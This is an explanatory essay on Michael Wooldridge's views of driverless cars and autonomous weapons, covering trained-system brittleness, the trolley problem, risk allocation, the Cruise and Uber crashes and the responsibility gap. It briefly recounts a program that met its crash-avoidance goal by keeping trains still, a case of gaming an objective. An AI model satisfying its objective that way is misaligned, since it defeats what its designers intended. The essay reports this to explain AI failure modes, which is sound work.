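# Michael Wooldridge on autonomous weapons and driverless cars

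## Who Michael Wooldridge is and why he discusses these two machines

Michael Wooldridge is a British computer scientist and professor of artificial intelligence (AI) at the University of Oxford who also explains his field to the public in books, broadcasts and lectures. He discusses the ethics of AI partly through two machines, the driverless car and the autonomous weapon. A driverless car does all the driving itself, at least on some roads, and no one is expected to watch or take over. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Wooldridge discusses both in his popular history of AI, *The Road to Conscious Machines* (2020), and in evidence to the British Parliament a year later, printed in the House of Lords Justice and Home Affairs Committee's *New technologies and the application of the law* (2021).

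### Research and public work

Wooldridge received his doctorate from Manchester in 1992, spent twelve years as a professor at Liverpool and moved to Oxford in 2012, according to the Large Agent Collider's biographical page, *Michael Wooldridge*. He headed Oxford's computer science department from 2014 to 2021. He is one of the founders of the study of multi-agent systems, in which several programs, each acting for a different owner, must interact. The Royal Academy of Engineering, in *Professor Michael Wooldridge FREng*, describes his article "Intelligent agents: Theory and practice" as the field's defining publication.

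In an interview with the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM, 2020), Wooldridge explained the idea through the assistants on people's phones. Siri already acts for its owner, but it does not arrange a meeting with another person's Siri. To do that, the assistants would have to cooperate and negotiate while each sought the best result for its owner. Wooldridge therefore analyses such dealings with game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice. Finance interests him for the same reason, since trading programs already buy and sell without human intervention. In the "Flash Crash" of 6 May 2010, automated markets lost billions of dollars in a few minutes. He argued that if programs are going to trade for people, people need to understand how those programs behave together and how to intervene safely. A car or a weapon that acts by itself poses much the same problem and puts lives at risk.

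Wooldridge's first book for general readers was a Ladybird guide to AI, published in 2018. In 2023 he presented the Royal Institution Christmas Lectures, an annual science series broadcast by the BBC, and became specialist adviser to a House of Lords inquiry on large language models, the programs behind chatbots. He won the Royal Society's 2025 Michael Faraday Prize, which rewards scientists for explaining their subject in lay terms, and the society announced his prize lecture in *This is not the AI we were promised* (2026).

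Ethics has also been part of his academic work. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Researcher Michael Wooldridge* describes an Oxford project with Paula Boddington to work towards a code of ethics for AI research. Its examples include autonomous vehicles and automated trading agents. He had earlier lectured on ethics to computing students at Liverpool. He told the House of Lords Justice and Home Affairs Committee that those students hated it, and that his case study then was software for downloading music illegally. He said students now demand ethics teaching because one of them with a laptop in a bedroom can change the outcome of an election on the other side of the world.

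### The two machines in the book

Pelican published Wooldridge's *The Road to Conscious Machines* in Britain in 2020, and Macmillan published it in the United States in 2021 as *A Brief History of Artificial Intelligence*. Wooldridge tells the history of AI largely through ideas that failed. In the introduction, which Macmillan has put online, he says he wants to explain what AI is and, perhaps more important, what it is not.

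Wooldridge thinks most AI work is not an attempt to build conscious machines with the full range of human abilities. He calls that ambition "the grand dream" and complains that public debate is fixated on it and on its nightmare versions, in which AI takes every job or escapes control and eliminates humanity. He objects partly because he thought in 2020 that such machines were remote, and partly because the "Hollywood dream", as he told ACM, distracts people from problems that already exist, such as biased algorithms, fake news and software that monitors and directs an employee's every action. He still held this view after chatbots had arrived. In a 2023 interview, *With the rise of LLMs, what should we really be concerned about?*, he called the existential threat overstated and the harms AI can already cause, some of them deadly, understated. His case about cars and weapons does not depend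 on whether he is right about the remoter danger, because a car can misread a road sign even if no one ever builds a machine capable of taking over.

The book's introduction presents driverless cars hopefully, as "a realistic prospect" alongside better medical scans and spoken translation. The ethical discussion comes much later. Walter Bodmer, an Oxford geneticist who worked with early computers, gives page references in his review, *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge's Book* (Bodmer, 2022). He lists the trolley problem on pages 247 to 253 and autonomous weapons on pages 282 to 287. The trolley problem is a thought experiment in which someone must choose between letting several people die and acting so that one dies instead. According to the table of contents on Douban, a Chinese catalogue of books, the trolley problem falls in the chapter "How We Imagine Things Might Go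 Wrong", which starts on page 237, and autonomous weapons in "How Things Might Actually Go Wrong", which starts on page 263.

Wooldridge places the trolley problem, the best-known ethical puzzle about driverless cars, among the imagined troubles. It appears near his dismissal of the singularity, the supposed moment when machines overtake human intelligence. A philosopher's review that shares the book's title, *The road to conscious machines* (Krzanowski, 2021), gives the section's heading as "We need to stop talking about the trolley problem." Wooldridge places autonomous weapons among the real dangers. He also regards driverless cars and the deaths they may cause as real, but he objects to one way of thinking about them.

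In *Can a machine think?*, a review for *Physics World*, Curtis (2020) found Wooldridge's treatment of the ethical issues even-handed but was not convinced that someone so embedded in the research community could really scrutinise the moral problems that non-expert users will face. This is a fair worry about perspective, but it does not point to an error in Wooldridge's reasoning.

### The hearing of 20 July 2021

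The transcript of the Lords hearing is the fullest publicly available record of that reasoning about the two machines together. The House of Lords Justice and Home Affairs Committee was studying advanced algorithms in law enforcement, and its agenda did not include transport or war. Wooldridge gave evidence by video with David Leslie, who led work on ethics at the Alan Turing Institute. He pitched his answers at beginners because the chair, Baroness Hamwee, had opened by calling her grounding in the subject "appallingly ill-educated".

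Wooldridge brought up driverless cars himself, as his "classic example", when Baroness Pidding asked what was special about AI. Baroness Shackleton later asked how anyone could train a car to decide whether to swerve around an unidentified object on a motorway. He replied that a car would simply try to do the safest thing, and that nobody should treat machines as moral agents, beings that can be held responsible for right and wrong. He made his one remark about weapons in the same answer, when he imagined a government blaming its drone for a bad choice. Lord Ricketts put his direct question about autonomous weapons to Leslie. The hearing therefore contains a detailed technical account of why driving is hard for a machine, but only a sentence or two on weapons.

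### Instructions and training

Wooldridge's account starts from the fact that computers follow instructions. He told the peers that an algorithm is a recipe, a list of steps so precise that a machine can carry them out without any understanding. Arithmetic suits computers because people already have the recipe and teach it in schools. Some things that people find easy have no known recipe, and driving a car includes one of them.

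Wooldridge said that the rules of the road are the easy part of programming a driverless car. The Highway Code, the official British guide for road users, "is just a recipe", and programmers can write down when to slow or signal. The hard part is perception, which means working out where the car is and identifying what surrounds it, such as a pedestrian, a cyclist or a dog that has just run into the road. Most people do this without effort but could not say how, so programmers cannot write down instructions for it.

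Engineers avoid this difficulty by training the system. A trained system learns what to do from examples instead of following instructions written by a programmer. Wooldridge illustrated this with face recognition on social media sites. A user repeatedly uploads pictures of a person and types in the name, until the program produces the right name for a new picture. The program contains a neural network, a large web of simple calculations. Each connection has a number, called a weight, that sets how strongly one calculation affects the next. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs match the examples.

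Wooldridge's caution is about trained systems rather than computer control in general. He told the committee that flying is "phenomenally safer" than it was fifty years ago, partly because computer code controls so much of the flight. That code is conventional software, which engineers have long experience of making robust. They can't build trained systems with the same assurance. The difference matters for a driverless car because it needs both kinds of software. Written rules can cover the Highway Code, but recognising a child in the road depends on training, and a rule about children doesn't help if the car mistakes the child for a shadow.

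A program can also learn something in training that its maker didn't intend. About fifteen years before the hearing, Wooldridge wrote a program to coordinate two trains on a circular track with a bridge, where the trains would crash if they were on the bridge together. He wanted the program to learn to avoid crashes, but it learned to keep the trains still because he had forgotten to tell it that they also had to move.

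### Brittle and opaque

Wooldridge's main warning to the peers was that trained systems are brittle, meaning that small changes in their input can make them fail badly in ways their makers cannot predict. A program might label a photograph of him as Lord Blunkett, who was sitting on the committee, after a change too slight for any person to notice. That would be a joke on social media, but subtle changes to a road sign, he said, can make a car's software misread it completely. He offered the example to show a kind of failure, and did not name a particular experiment or estimate how often this happens on real roads.

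The failure is dangerous because it is unlike human error. Human drivers may misread signs in fog or when tired, but other people can anticipate those conditions and allow for them. A brittle system can misread an altered sign that looks normal to everyone else on the road, so nobody knows to allow for the mistake.

He added that the systems are black boxes. Training produces only a very long list of numbers, the weights, and "that list of numbers does not mean anything to anybody". An engineer who suspects a fault in conventional software can read the code and look for the faulty line. A trained system has no such line, so the engineer has to try inputs and see what happens, which reveals only the failures that someone thought to test for.

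How much this matters depends on the use. Wooldridge described using a translation app in a hotel room in China to read the instructions for the air conditioning. The translation was not brilliant, but it was good enough. He asked whether the peers would trust the same technology to translate the manual for a Boeing 747. Translation software has improved since 2021, but a better average does not by itself show that the software no longer makes rare, unforeseeable mistakes, which are tolerable in the hotel room but not in the aircraft.

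Baroness Hallett said she was terrified. Wooldridge later told the committee that many researchers were working on brittleness but did not have answers yet, and he advised extreme caution wherever a trained system has consequences for people. He makes a related complaint about newer systems in the summary of his February 2026 lecture for the Royal Society, where he describes chatbots as hopelessly inconsistent and unaware of the limits of their own knowledge. Chatbots produce text, so this is not evidence about how well present-day driverless cars detect their surroundings.

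He had described a further difficulty with cars for ACM the year before. Developers can train a car for most situations, but there is "a very long tail" of circumstances that nobody anticipates. In those circumstances, a human driver relies on common sense and experience of the world, which the car lacks. The car must also share the road with people, who are unpredictable and do not always obey the rules.

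### What the car and the weapon have in common

Engineers grade automated driving by levels, and Wooldridge used two of them in that interview. At level 5, a vehicle has no steering wheel and its occupants never intervene. Level 4 is full automation within limits, such as a low-speed taxi on a fixed route between an airport and a city centre. He expected level 4 relatively soon and thought level 5 was a much bigger challenge. Both count as driverless cars here, but a car with advanced cruise control, such as Tesla's Autopilot, does not, because its driver is supposed to keep watching. Some of the deaths that critics blame on autonomous cars involved cars of this last kind. Curtis mentions fatal accidents that happened when the human drivers were not paying attention.

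A weapon is autonomous when its software chooses the target and attacks without waiting for a person's approval, although governments and experts dispute exactly where to draw the line. A drone is a remote-controlled weapon while a pilot on the ground steers it and decides when to fire, however much software it carries.

Unlike most of the other systems Wooldridge discussed with the peers, both machines turn a computer's output directly into physical force. If a website puts the wrong name on a photograph, the user can correct it, and when a police program recommends keeping a suspect in custody, an officer still makes the decision, at least formally. But a driverless car that mistakes a cyclist for empty road keeps going, and at motorway speed a passenger, if there is one, may not have time to intervene. An autonomous weapon, by definition, needs no human approval to act once it is active.

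The claim that brittleness makes autonomous weapons dangerous is a short inference from cars to weapons, not something Wooldridge told the committee. A weapon that chooses targets with a trained system has to distinguish soldiers from civilians, much as a car has to distinguish pedestrians from lamp posts, but the weapon faces an enemy with good reason to tamper with what its sensors detect. Opacity is also a problem for weapons. Lord Ricketts told the House of Lords Justice and Home Affairs Committee that he did not know how anyone would establish whether such a weapon's decision had complied with the rules of war. The comparison is limited because killing someone is a malfunction in a car but may be what a weapon was designed to do.

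## Whether driverless cars need to solve the trolley problem

The trolley problem is older than any serious plan for a driverless car. According to Communications of the ACM, the British philosopher Philippa Foot asked readers to imagine the driver of a runaway tram who must choose between two tracks. Five men are working on one track and one man on the other, and the tram will kill anyone on the track it takes. Most people think the driver may steer towards the one man. Foot compared this with a surgeon who could kill one patient and use the organs to save five others. Most people think that would be wrong, although in both cases one person dies and five live. Foot argued that the cases differ because the driver will kill someone whatever he does, while the surgeon can choose to let five people die, and the duty not to kill is stronger than the duty to help. In later versions, a bystander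 can pull a lever to divert the trolley, or push a man off a bridge to stop it.

*Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* (Keeling, 2019) describes a driverless version of the trolley problem, in which a car can carry on and kill five pedestrians or swerve and kill its passenger. A human driver would have a moment to react, but a manufacturer can think about the case for months before selling the car. The philosopher Patrick Lin, quoted in *The folly of trolleys* (Roff, 2018), argues that the designers therefore bear more responsibility for a bad outcome.

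### The Moral Machine

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Machine experiment*, put such cases to the public through a website, where visitors judged thirteen dilemmas. In a typical one, a car's brakes fail as it approaches a crossing, and it must either stay on course or swerve, with different people dying in each case. The researchers varied the victims' age, fitness and social status, among other things. They gathered 40 million decisions in ten languages from 233 countries and territories, although MIT News reported that only 130 countries supplied at least 100 responses.

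Most people wanted the car to spare the larger number. According to the summary in *Answer Set Programming Rightful Machines* (Wright, 2019), most also preferred to spare the young over the old, females over males, people of higher status over those of lower status, and the fit over the unfit. Most chose to spare law-abiding bystanders over jaywalkers. These preferences varied around the world. Awad and colleagues found three major clusters of countries, and the differences between them correlated with modern institutions and long-standing cultural traits.

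The researchers hoped that the results would contribute to socially acceptable principles for machines, but a popular preference may still be a bad one. *Why the moral machine is a monster* (2019) calls many of the preferences seriously mistaken and some repugnant, such as sparing the rich at the expense of the poor. *How does the method change what we measure?* mentions that a German government commission on the ethics of automated driving had already ruled out choosing between victims by their individual characteristics.

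The dilemmas are also unlike real driving. Awad and colleagues acknowledged, in a passage quoted in *Trolleys, crashes, and perception*, that their imaginary car identifies everyone and predicts every death with complete certainty. No camera can detect a pedestrian's social status. Wooldridge regards perception as the hardest part of building a driverless car, so for him the assumption of certainty removes the main engineering problem.

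### Wooldridge's answer

According to Krzanowski, Wooldridge treats the trolley problem in his 2020 book as too simple to be meaningful yet too complex for existing machines to solve. He asks how anyone can expect a machine to solve a problem that people cannot. Bodmer took the same pages to show how difficult, perhaps impossible, it is to introduce morality into the control of a car. He also wondered why the trolley driver cannot choose to kill himself, an option he thought likely to arise with a driverless car. The case of the swerving car and its passenger comes close to that option, except that someone else has decided for the passenger.

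Human disagreement about the trolley problem doesn't settle whether driverless cars need to solve it, because a car whose brakes fail will take some path even if philosophers never agree on the right one. The disagreement is a stronger objection to training a car to make moral choices. Roff explains that a system that learns from rewards needs somebody to specify which outcomes to reward. Engineers would have to decide the right answer to each dilemma and then run the car through it hundreds or thousands of times. They could survey people's preferences, but the results wouldn't show whether those preferences are right.

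Wooldridge gave a fuller answer to the House of Lords Justice and Home Affairs Committee in July 2021, after Baroness Shackleton asked about the object on the motorway. He expected engineers to write "risk averse" code, so that a car that did not understand a situation would get itself to a safe place. The car would not reason about whether there was a nun on one side of the road and a freckled child on the other, and he did not think anyone should want it to.

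Wooldridge's prediction of how the car will behave can be tested against experience, but his objection to ethical reasoning by cars is a moral view that depends on his wider worry that organisations will use "ethical" machines to escape blame. David Leslie, the other witness, thought it was more urgent to give designers a way of settling conflicts between values before they build the system. Wooldridge could accept that, but his own answer makes the designers' task sound purely technical.

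There are good reasons to accept Wooldridge's prediction that cars will not deliberate about victims. Keeling reports an argument by the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich that a car moving slowly enough to make a meaningful choice can usually avoid the dilemma. On this argument, a car moving too fast to avoid it probably lacks the control to choose who gets hurt. A bus swerving into the car's lane on a narrow bridge might be an exception, but such cases are far from ordinary driving. Engineers complain that the trolley problem draws attention to very rare events.

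Roff adds that a driverless car makes a series of decisions rather than one big one. She expected many cars to use a mathematical model called a partially observed Markov decision process. In this model the car has incomplete information about its surroundings, so it assigns probabilities to the possible situations, takes an action, observes the result, revises the probabilities and acts again. Its policy, the rule for choosing actions based on those probabilities, is designed to maximize expected reward over time. Such a car might slow down because of a small chance that a pedestrian will step out, long before it faces a choice between victims.

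### Whose risk the car reduces

Even this cautious car needs a measure of what counts as a good result. Keeling uses the standard theory of decisions under risk to show where the measure enters. For each action, the car considers the different ways the world might be, multiplies its confidence in each by the value of the outcome there, and adds up the results:

expected value of action *a* = Σ cr(ω) × u(*a*, ω)

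Here ω is a possible state of the world, such as one in which the pedestrian steps out. The term cr(ω) is the car's confidence that ω is the actual state, and u(*a*, ω) is the value of the outcome if the car takes action *a* in that state. Better sensors improve the confidence figures, but an engineer can't use them to work out how bad a passenger's death is compared with a cyclist's, or whether killing someone is worse than failing to save them.

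Keeling thinks trolley cases help with these values even if no car is ever in one. He compares the cases to the ideal gas law. No gas is ideal, but the law helps explain how real gases behave because it isolates the relation between a few properties. A trolley case is supposed to isolate a moral difference in the same way.

One of Keeling's examples bears on Wooldridge's phrase about minimising risk. A motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. A driverless car can brake and let the motorcycle kill several pedestrians, or accelerate into the motorcyclist, killing him and saving them. Code that minimised the total expected number of deaths would hit the motorcyclist. Keeling thinks it is surely permissible for the car to brake instead, and Wooldridge's "risk averse" car presumably would. Its makers would then have made an ethical judgement by accepting a limit on what the car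 may do to reduce harm.

The same issue arises in ordinary traffic. Prospect's *Driverless cars and a new kind of trolley problem* quotes a defender of the trolley problem, who points out that a car's position in its lane, or how aggressively it overtakes, can shift risk between cyclists, passengers and pedestrians.

An invented example shows how small shifts add up. Suppose that moving 30 centimetres further from a cyclist when overtaking cuts the cyclist's risk of death by 2 in 10 million, but raises the passenger's by 1 in 10 million because the car is closer to oncoming traffic. Nobody would notice this on a single journey, but over 100 million such passes, 20 fewer cyclists and 10 more passengers would die.

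If every death counts equally, the car should move over. A manufacturer that put its customers first would keep the car where it was, and could still truthfully say that it had minimised risk, meaning the risk to passengers. If the passenger's extra risk were also 2 in 10 million, the totals would be equal and the instruction to minimise risk would not determine whether the car should move. The car does no ethical reasoning in any of these cases, since its makers have made the choice by setting the distance.

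This is a serious gap in Wooldridge's answer, though trolley cases may not be the best way to fill it. The passenger chose to ride in the car and benefits from the trip, while the cyclist never agreed to share the road with this particular car. Critics say trolley cases leave out such facts about responsibility and special obligations. Keeling fairly replies that a case can reveal one relevant consideration without revealing them all, but an engineer choosing a passing distance still needs the rest.

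Some philosophers have proposed formulas for how a driverless car should act in a crash, including one that picks the action giving the worst-placed person the best chance of survival. Keeling also concedes that such formulas assume knowledge a car won't have and do not suit cars that learn to drive from examples. He and Wooldridge have similar views on what the car should compute in an emergency, but they disagree about whether its designers can learn anything from the trolley problem.

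### What traffic law settles

Chris Gerdes, a Stanford engineer who worked on the question with Ford, thinks society has largely answered it already. In Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023), he argues that drivers owe one another a duty of care, which traffic laws and court decisions spell out. A driverless car should obey those laws except when it must break one to avoid a collision, for example by crossing a double yellow line to miss a bicycle when nothing is coming the other way.

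If something is coming, the car may not swerve into it. When another road user creates the danger, for example by running a red light, the car should do everything physically possible to avoid hitting that person without involving anyone else in the collision. It does not compare the number or worth of the possible victims. Gerdes thinks nobody could make that comparison reliably in the time available, and that a manufacturer whose car sacrificed one person to save five would probably face heavy liability.

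This supports Wooldridge's view that engineers can design a careful car without programming it to rank lives. It also improves on his answer by specifying whose safety the car may not sacrifice. Gerdes still says it is fair to ask carmakers what a car would do when a crash is unavoidable, because it will behave in some way whether they planned the behaviour or it emerged from their rules.

The duty of care helps least when nobody has broken it. This can happen with mechanical failures, fallen trees and sinkholes, which Gerdes himself mentions, and with brake failure, the standard Moral Machine scenario. The law also allows a range of driving. Britain's Highway Code now advises drivers to leave at least 1.5 metres when overtaking a cyclist at up to 30 miles per hour. A car could leave 1.6 metres or 1.9 metres and comply either way, so the manufacturer still has to make the choice in the cyclist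 example.

### Getting to a safe place

Wooldridge's other safeguard is that the car retreats to safety when it does not understand what is happening. A crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 shows how this can go wrong. A human driver hit a woman crossing the road and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then started moving again to pull over, dragging her about twenty feet.

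The following month, Cruise explained the error in a recall report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road safety regulator. The software had misread the collision as a side impact and made the car pull out of the traffic lane, when it should have stayed still. Pulling over is often sensible, since a stopped car may cause another crash or block an ambulance, but it was very dangerous with a person underneath the taxi.

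One unusual crash, which a human driver began, does not discredit pulling over as a general policy, but it does expose a difficulty in Wooldridge's description. A car can retreat from a situation it cannot interpret only if it detects that failure. The Cruise taxi misinterpreted the collision and acted on the error. Given the brittleness Wooldridge warned the peers about, a car's confidence in its interpretation may be highest just when it needs to stop and wait for help. The car must also choose a safe place using the same perception that may have failed.

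### Written code and learned driving

Wooldridge told the committee that the engineers "very carefully write" the code that keeps a car safe. This seems to conflict with his earlier point that a car's perception has to come from training. Both can be true if the car learns through training to recognise what is on the road, and conventional code decides how it responds. Engineers could then inspect the rule that sets the passing distance, even if they could not fully explain how the car recognised the cyclist.

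That division weakens when the car also learns how to drive. According to Keeling, Himmelreich warned in 2018 that trolley cases suit explicit rules, whereas neural networks were becoming prominent in AI. The division also weakens in Roff's account of learning from rewards, in which engineers define the objective and the system works out a policy through repeated trials, which can include many failures. She cites a Carnegie Mellon project in which a drone crashed more than 11,500 times while learning to navigate.

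A car that learns to drive is even less likely to contain a list of moral rules about nuns and children, but its engineers may also never have chosen how it divides risk. If it learns from human drivers, it could pick up their habit of passing cyclists too closely, and no line of code would show this. Its makers would have to discover the habit by testing and then decide whether to train it away. "Carefully written" therefore describes such a car poorly, and its makers can promise at most that they tested it carefully. They still choose the objectives, the examples and the standard for release, and Roff thinks these choices deserve the scrutiny that now goes to trolley cases.

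### The safety record

In 2021 Wooldridge said that driverless cars would work and become commonplace "at some point in the future". Waymo, a sister company of Google, now carries paying passengers in several American cities with nobody at the wheel, but driverless cars are still far from commonplace.

Driverless cars are best compared with human drivers, who set a low standard. In *Driverless Cars and Human Error*, Defant (2026) cites official figures of 39,254 deaths on American roads in 2024, or 1.19 for every 100 million vehicle miles, and an early estimate of 36,640 for 2025. Distracted driving killed 3,208 people in 2024. Defant also lists failures by driverless cars, including confusion near construction zones, a car passing a stopped school bus, and a Waymo that struck a child in January 2026.

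In 2025, Waymo researchers led by Kristofer Kusano compared the company's cars with human drivers, using data from 56.7 million driverless miles up to that January. They estimated that Waymo's cars had 85 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had in the same areas, 92 per cent fewer that injured pedestrians, and 82 per cent fewer that injured cyclists or motorcyclists. The company has an interest in the result, and the figures describe only the cities where it chose to operate. But they are relevant to the argument about whose risk a car reduces. If a car is much safer for everyone outside it, a manufacturer's choices about the remaining risk still matter, but less than the decision to replace a human driver.

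Deaths are harder to compare because they are rare relative to the distance people drive. At the 2024 rate, American drivers cover about 84 million miles for each death. A fleet would have to drive roughly 250 million miles without a death before its record was unlikely to be due to chance. City taxis also drive on a different mix of roads from the country as a whole. In *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, Slotkin (2026) argues that driverless cars could save tens of thousands of lives a year. Saving that many in the United States would mean replacing most human driving, a much larger step than running a successful taxi service. In *AI vs. Human Drivers*, Schneier is wary of the enthusiasm and remarks that one newspaper article calling the cars a public health breakthrough reads as if Waymo had paid for it.

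### A fault in every car at once

Wooldridge's latest warning about driverless cars is about a kind of disaster that may not show up in an average crash rate. RNZ's *Oxford professor's AI disaster warning* (2026), reporting on his Royal Society lecture that February, paraphrases him as saying that a lethal software update for autonomous vehicles could permanently damage public trust in AI. His other example is an AI-driven breach of airline systems. According to RNZ, he predicts that something of this kind will happen because companies are rushing products to market. Hertford College's *Professor Michael Wooldridge delivers Faraday Prize Lecture at Royal Society* (2026) reports that he said the talk was not a critique of AI and called learning to deploy these systems safely one of the foremost technological challenges.

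An update is dangerous because every car in a fleet may run the same software, whereas a human driver who falls asleep doesn't make drivers in other cities fall asleep. As another invented example, suppose each of 10,000 human drivers has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious error on any given day. They would average one error a day, and a day with a hundred errors would be all but impossible. Now suppose a fleet of 10,000 identical cars has a 1 in 10,000 chance each day of receiving an update that makes them all fail. The average is still one failure a day, but the fleet would probably run for years without trouble and then have 10,000 failures at once.

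Real faults are rarely so complete. A bad update might cause problems only in heavy rain or at one type of junction, and a company can limit the damage by sending new software to a few cars first. Shared software also lets engineers correct a mistake in every car, which nobody can do with human drivers. After the San Francisco crash, Cruise recalled 950 vehicles, all with the same faulty response to a collision, and fixed the fault with a software update. But millions of safe miles driven with one version are weaker evidence that the next is safe, especially if the update changes a trained system whose failures are hard to predict.

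Cruise's history gives some support to the fear about trust. Within weeks of the crash, California suspended its driverless permits and the company withdrew its driverless cars nationwide. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024. The public can also react strongly to much less serious incidents. James O'Malley (2026) describes in his newsletter, *Odds and Ends of History*, how one of Waymo's autonomous taxis collided with a motorbike in London on 27 June 2026, and many people online treated a photograph of the scene as proof that such vehicles were too dangerous for British streets. Even so, Waymo kept expanding after Cruise failed, which suggests that the damage from one injured pedestrian was largely limited to Cruise. A fault that killed people in several cities on the same day would test public trust much more severely.

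## Who is responsible for what an autonomous machine does

When Baroness Shackleton asked in July 2021 how anyone could train a machine to have morals, Wooldridge questioned whether anyone should want to. His short reply to the House of Lords Justice and Home Affairs Committee contains a complete argument:

1. A moral agent is an individual who can tell right from wrong and understand the consequences of its actions in those terms.
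2. AI systems cannot do this, and will not be able to any time soon.
3. If people treat AI systems as moral agents anyway, organisations and governments will use them to disown their own responsibilities.
4. People should therefore regard AI systems as tools, and the organisations that write and deploy them should answer for what they do.

Wooldridge illustrated the danger with a government that excuses an attack by saying, "Our drone was very naughty." The government claims that it trained the drone to do the right thing, but the drone somehow chose wrongly.

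This worry about excuses would remain even if machines learned to tell right from wrong. Wooldridge treated it as a separate point, since he said he would not want to go down that road "in any case". A government whose drone understood morality would have just as much to gain by blaming it, and its excuse would be more convincing. Armies already consist of moral agents, and a general who sends badly trained soldiers into a village is still responsible when one of them fires. Chatbots now discuss right and wrong fluently, and people disagree about whether they understand any of it, but Wooldridge doesn't need to settle that dispute to make his point.

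The worry is a reason to hold organisations responsible for their machines, whatever the machines turn out to be. It does not prove that machines are merely tools, because people can use a true belief as a bad excuse. Even if the drone is not responsible for the attack, it does not follow that a person is. Two philosophers have argued that nobody may be responsible.

### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose differently. With ordinary products, the operating instructions determine whether the user or the manufacturer has control. If a candle burns normally and the user's house catches fire, the user is responsible, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes, because nobody expects candles to do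 that.

A machine that keeps learning while in use fits neither case. Its maker cannot know what it will learn from its surroundings, and its owner cannot find out from the manual. Matthias imagines a robot dog that learns that galloping saves its battery, and then runs into a child. The maker did not program it to gallop, and the parents only switched it on. Matthias concludes that neither can fairly be blamed, and he doubts that society will give up such machines. This is the responsibility gap, in which a machine does harm and no person seems fairly to blame because nobody controlled or could foresee what it did.

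Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applies the argument to war. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, and asks who could be put on trial. The programmers may have warned the army that this could happen. If the weapon learns from experience, blaming the programmers is like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do. The commanding officer launched the aircraft but did not choose the target. Punishing the machine makes no sense unless it can suffer. Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to control fully but not mature enough to bear the blame. He also holds that a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it, so he concludes that using these weapons would be wrong.

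Wooldridge's own warning about brittleness strengthens the objection, because a company's lawyer could use it in the company's defence. Paula Boddington met the same difficulty in her work on a code of ethics, for which the Future of Life Institute recommended a grant of $125,000. Such a code puts the duty on people, as Wooldridge's evidence to the Lords did, but Boddington pointed out that professional codes assume people have control over what they make. An engineer whose building collapses cannot plead ignorance, but according to the institute's account of her work, the makers of an opaque AI system can legitimately argue that they could not have anticipated its mistake.

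Wooldridge has a partial answer to Sparrow. Sparrow concedes that if a weapon is merely unpredictable, an officer might be held responsible for it, as for artillery shells that land off target. He finds a gap in responsibility only when the weapon really makes its own choices, and Wooldridge told the committee that AI systems have no comprehension of what they are doing. The comparison with artillery is imperfect, though, because gunners know roughly how widely their shells scatter, and nobody has a similar figure for a system that fails in ways its makers do not understand.

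### Blame for deploying it, and payment without blame

Lauwaert and Oimann (2025), in *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, reject the idea that responsibility requires control at the moment of harm. They describe a driver with epilepsy who knows that a seizure is possible, drives anyway, has one and injures a cyclist. The driver could not control the car during the seizure but is still responsible, because they knew the risk and chose to take it. Similarly, someone who deploys an autonomous machine does not know when it will fail but knows what kinds of accident it could cause.

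An organisation that knows its system is brittle and can fail unpredictably, but puts it on the road anyway, cannot claim to be surprised when it fails. The brittleness is then a reason to blame the organisation rather than excuse it. Boddington advises researchers to tell people how much they know and do not know about a system, which would make it even harder to claim surprise.

Lauwaert and Oimann are less convincing about whom to blame. They think the most obvious culprits are the commander who deploys a weapon and the occupant of a driverless car. Wooldridge's choice, the organisations that write and deploy the software, is better. The company behind a driverless taxi has the test results and decides when the car is ready, while the person who hails it knows as little about its software as a bus passenger knows about the brakes.

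Lauwaert and Oimann concede that a gap in responsibility may remain where nobody could have foreseen the harm. Responsibility is also hard to assign when the harm was foreseeable but the risk was reasonable. The driver with epilepsy could have avoided the risk by taking a bus. But a company whose cars injure far fewer people than human drivers do may be right to release them, even though it knows they will eventually kill someone. If that death results from a fault that no sensible test would have found, it is hard to say that anyone behaved badly.

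The law can deal with such cases through liability without fault. The company or its insurer pays because its machine caused the harm, and the victim does not have to prove that anyone was careless. Matthias anticipated both this reply and the one about deployment. In his footnotes he allowed that a manufacturer might be to blame for selling a machine without advertising its dangers, and that insurance and taxation spread the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault. But he thought neither made anyone responsible for the particular harm.

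He is right about that, but in a road accident it may not matter much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people do not assume someone is responsible for every event, and that the real issue may be how to distribute risk. The bombing Sparrow describes is harder to settle with money. He thinks the relatives of the dead are entitled to know who was responsible and why, and compensation would not give them those answers.

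### The death of Elaine Herzberg

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber employed a safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, to watch the road and take over if necessary, so the car was not driverless in the sense used here. Vasquez was looking down at her phone, which was streaming a television programme.

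The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the label changed, it discarded the record of her movements, so it did not recognise that she was heading into the car's path. Uber's engineers had not designed it to allow for people crossing the road outside marked crossings. They had built in a one-second delay before emergency braking to avoid stopping for false alarms, and had disabled Volvo's built-in emergency braking whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber had also reduced the crew of its test cars from two people to one.

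In 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide the next year, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Uber had settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash.

There is no real responsibility gap here. Everybody knows that people cross roads where they are not supposed to, even if nobody could have predicted the exact sequence of wrong labels, and Uber chose the braking delay and the size of the crew. By Lauwaert and Oimann's standard, the company is a strong candidate for blame. So is Vasquez, whose job was to watch the road. The safety board cited her inattention, as well as Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its drivers, but only Vasquez faced charges. The settlement compensated the family quickly, but no court examined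 the company's decisions.

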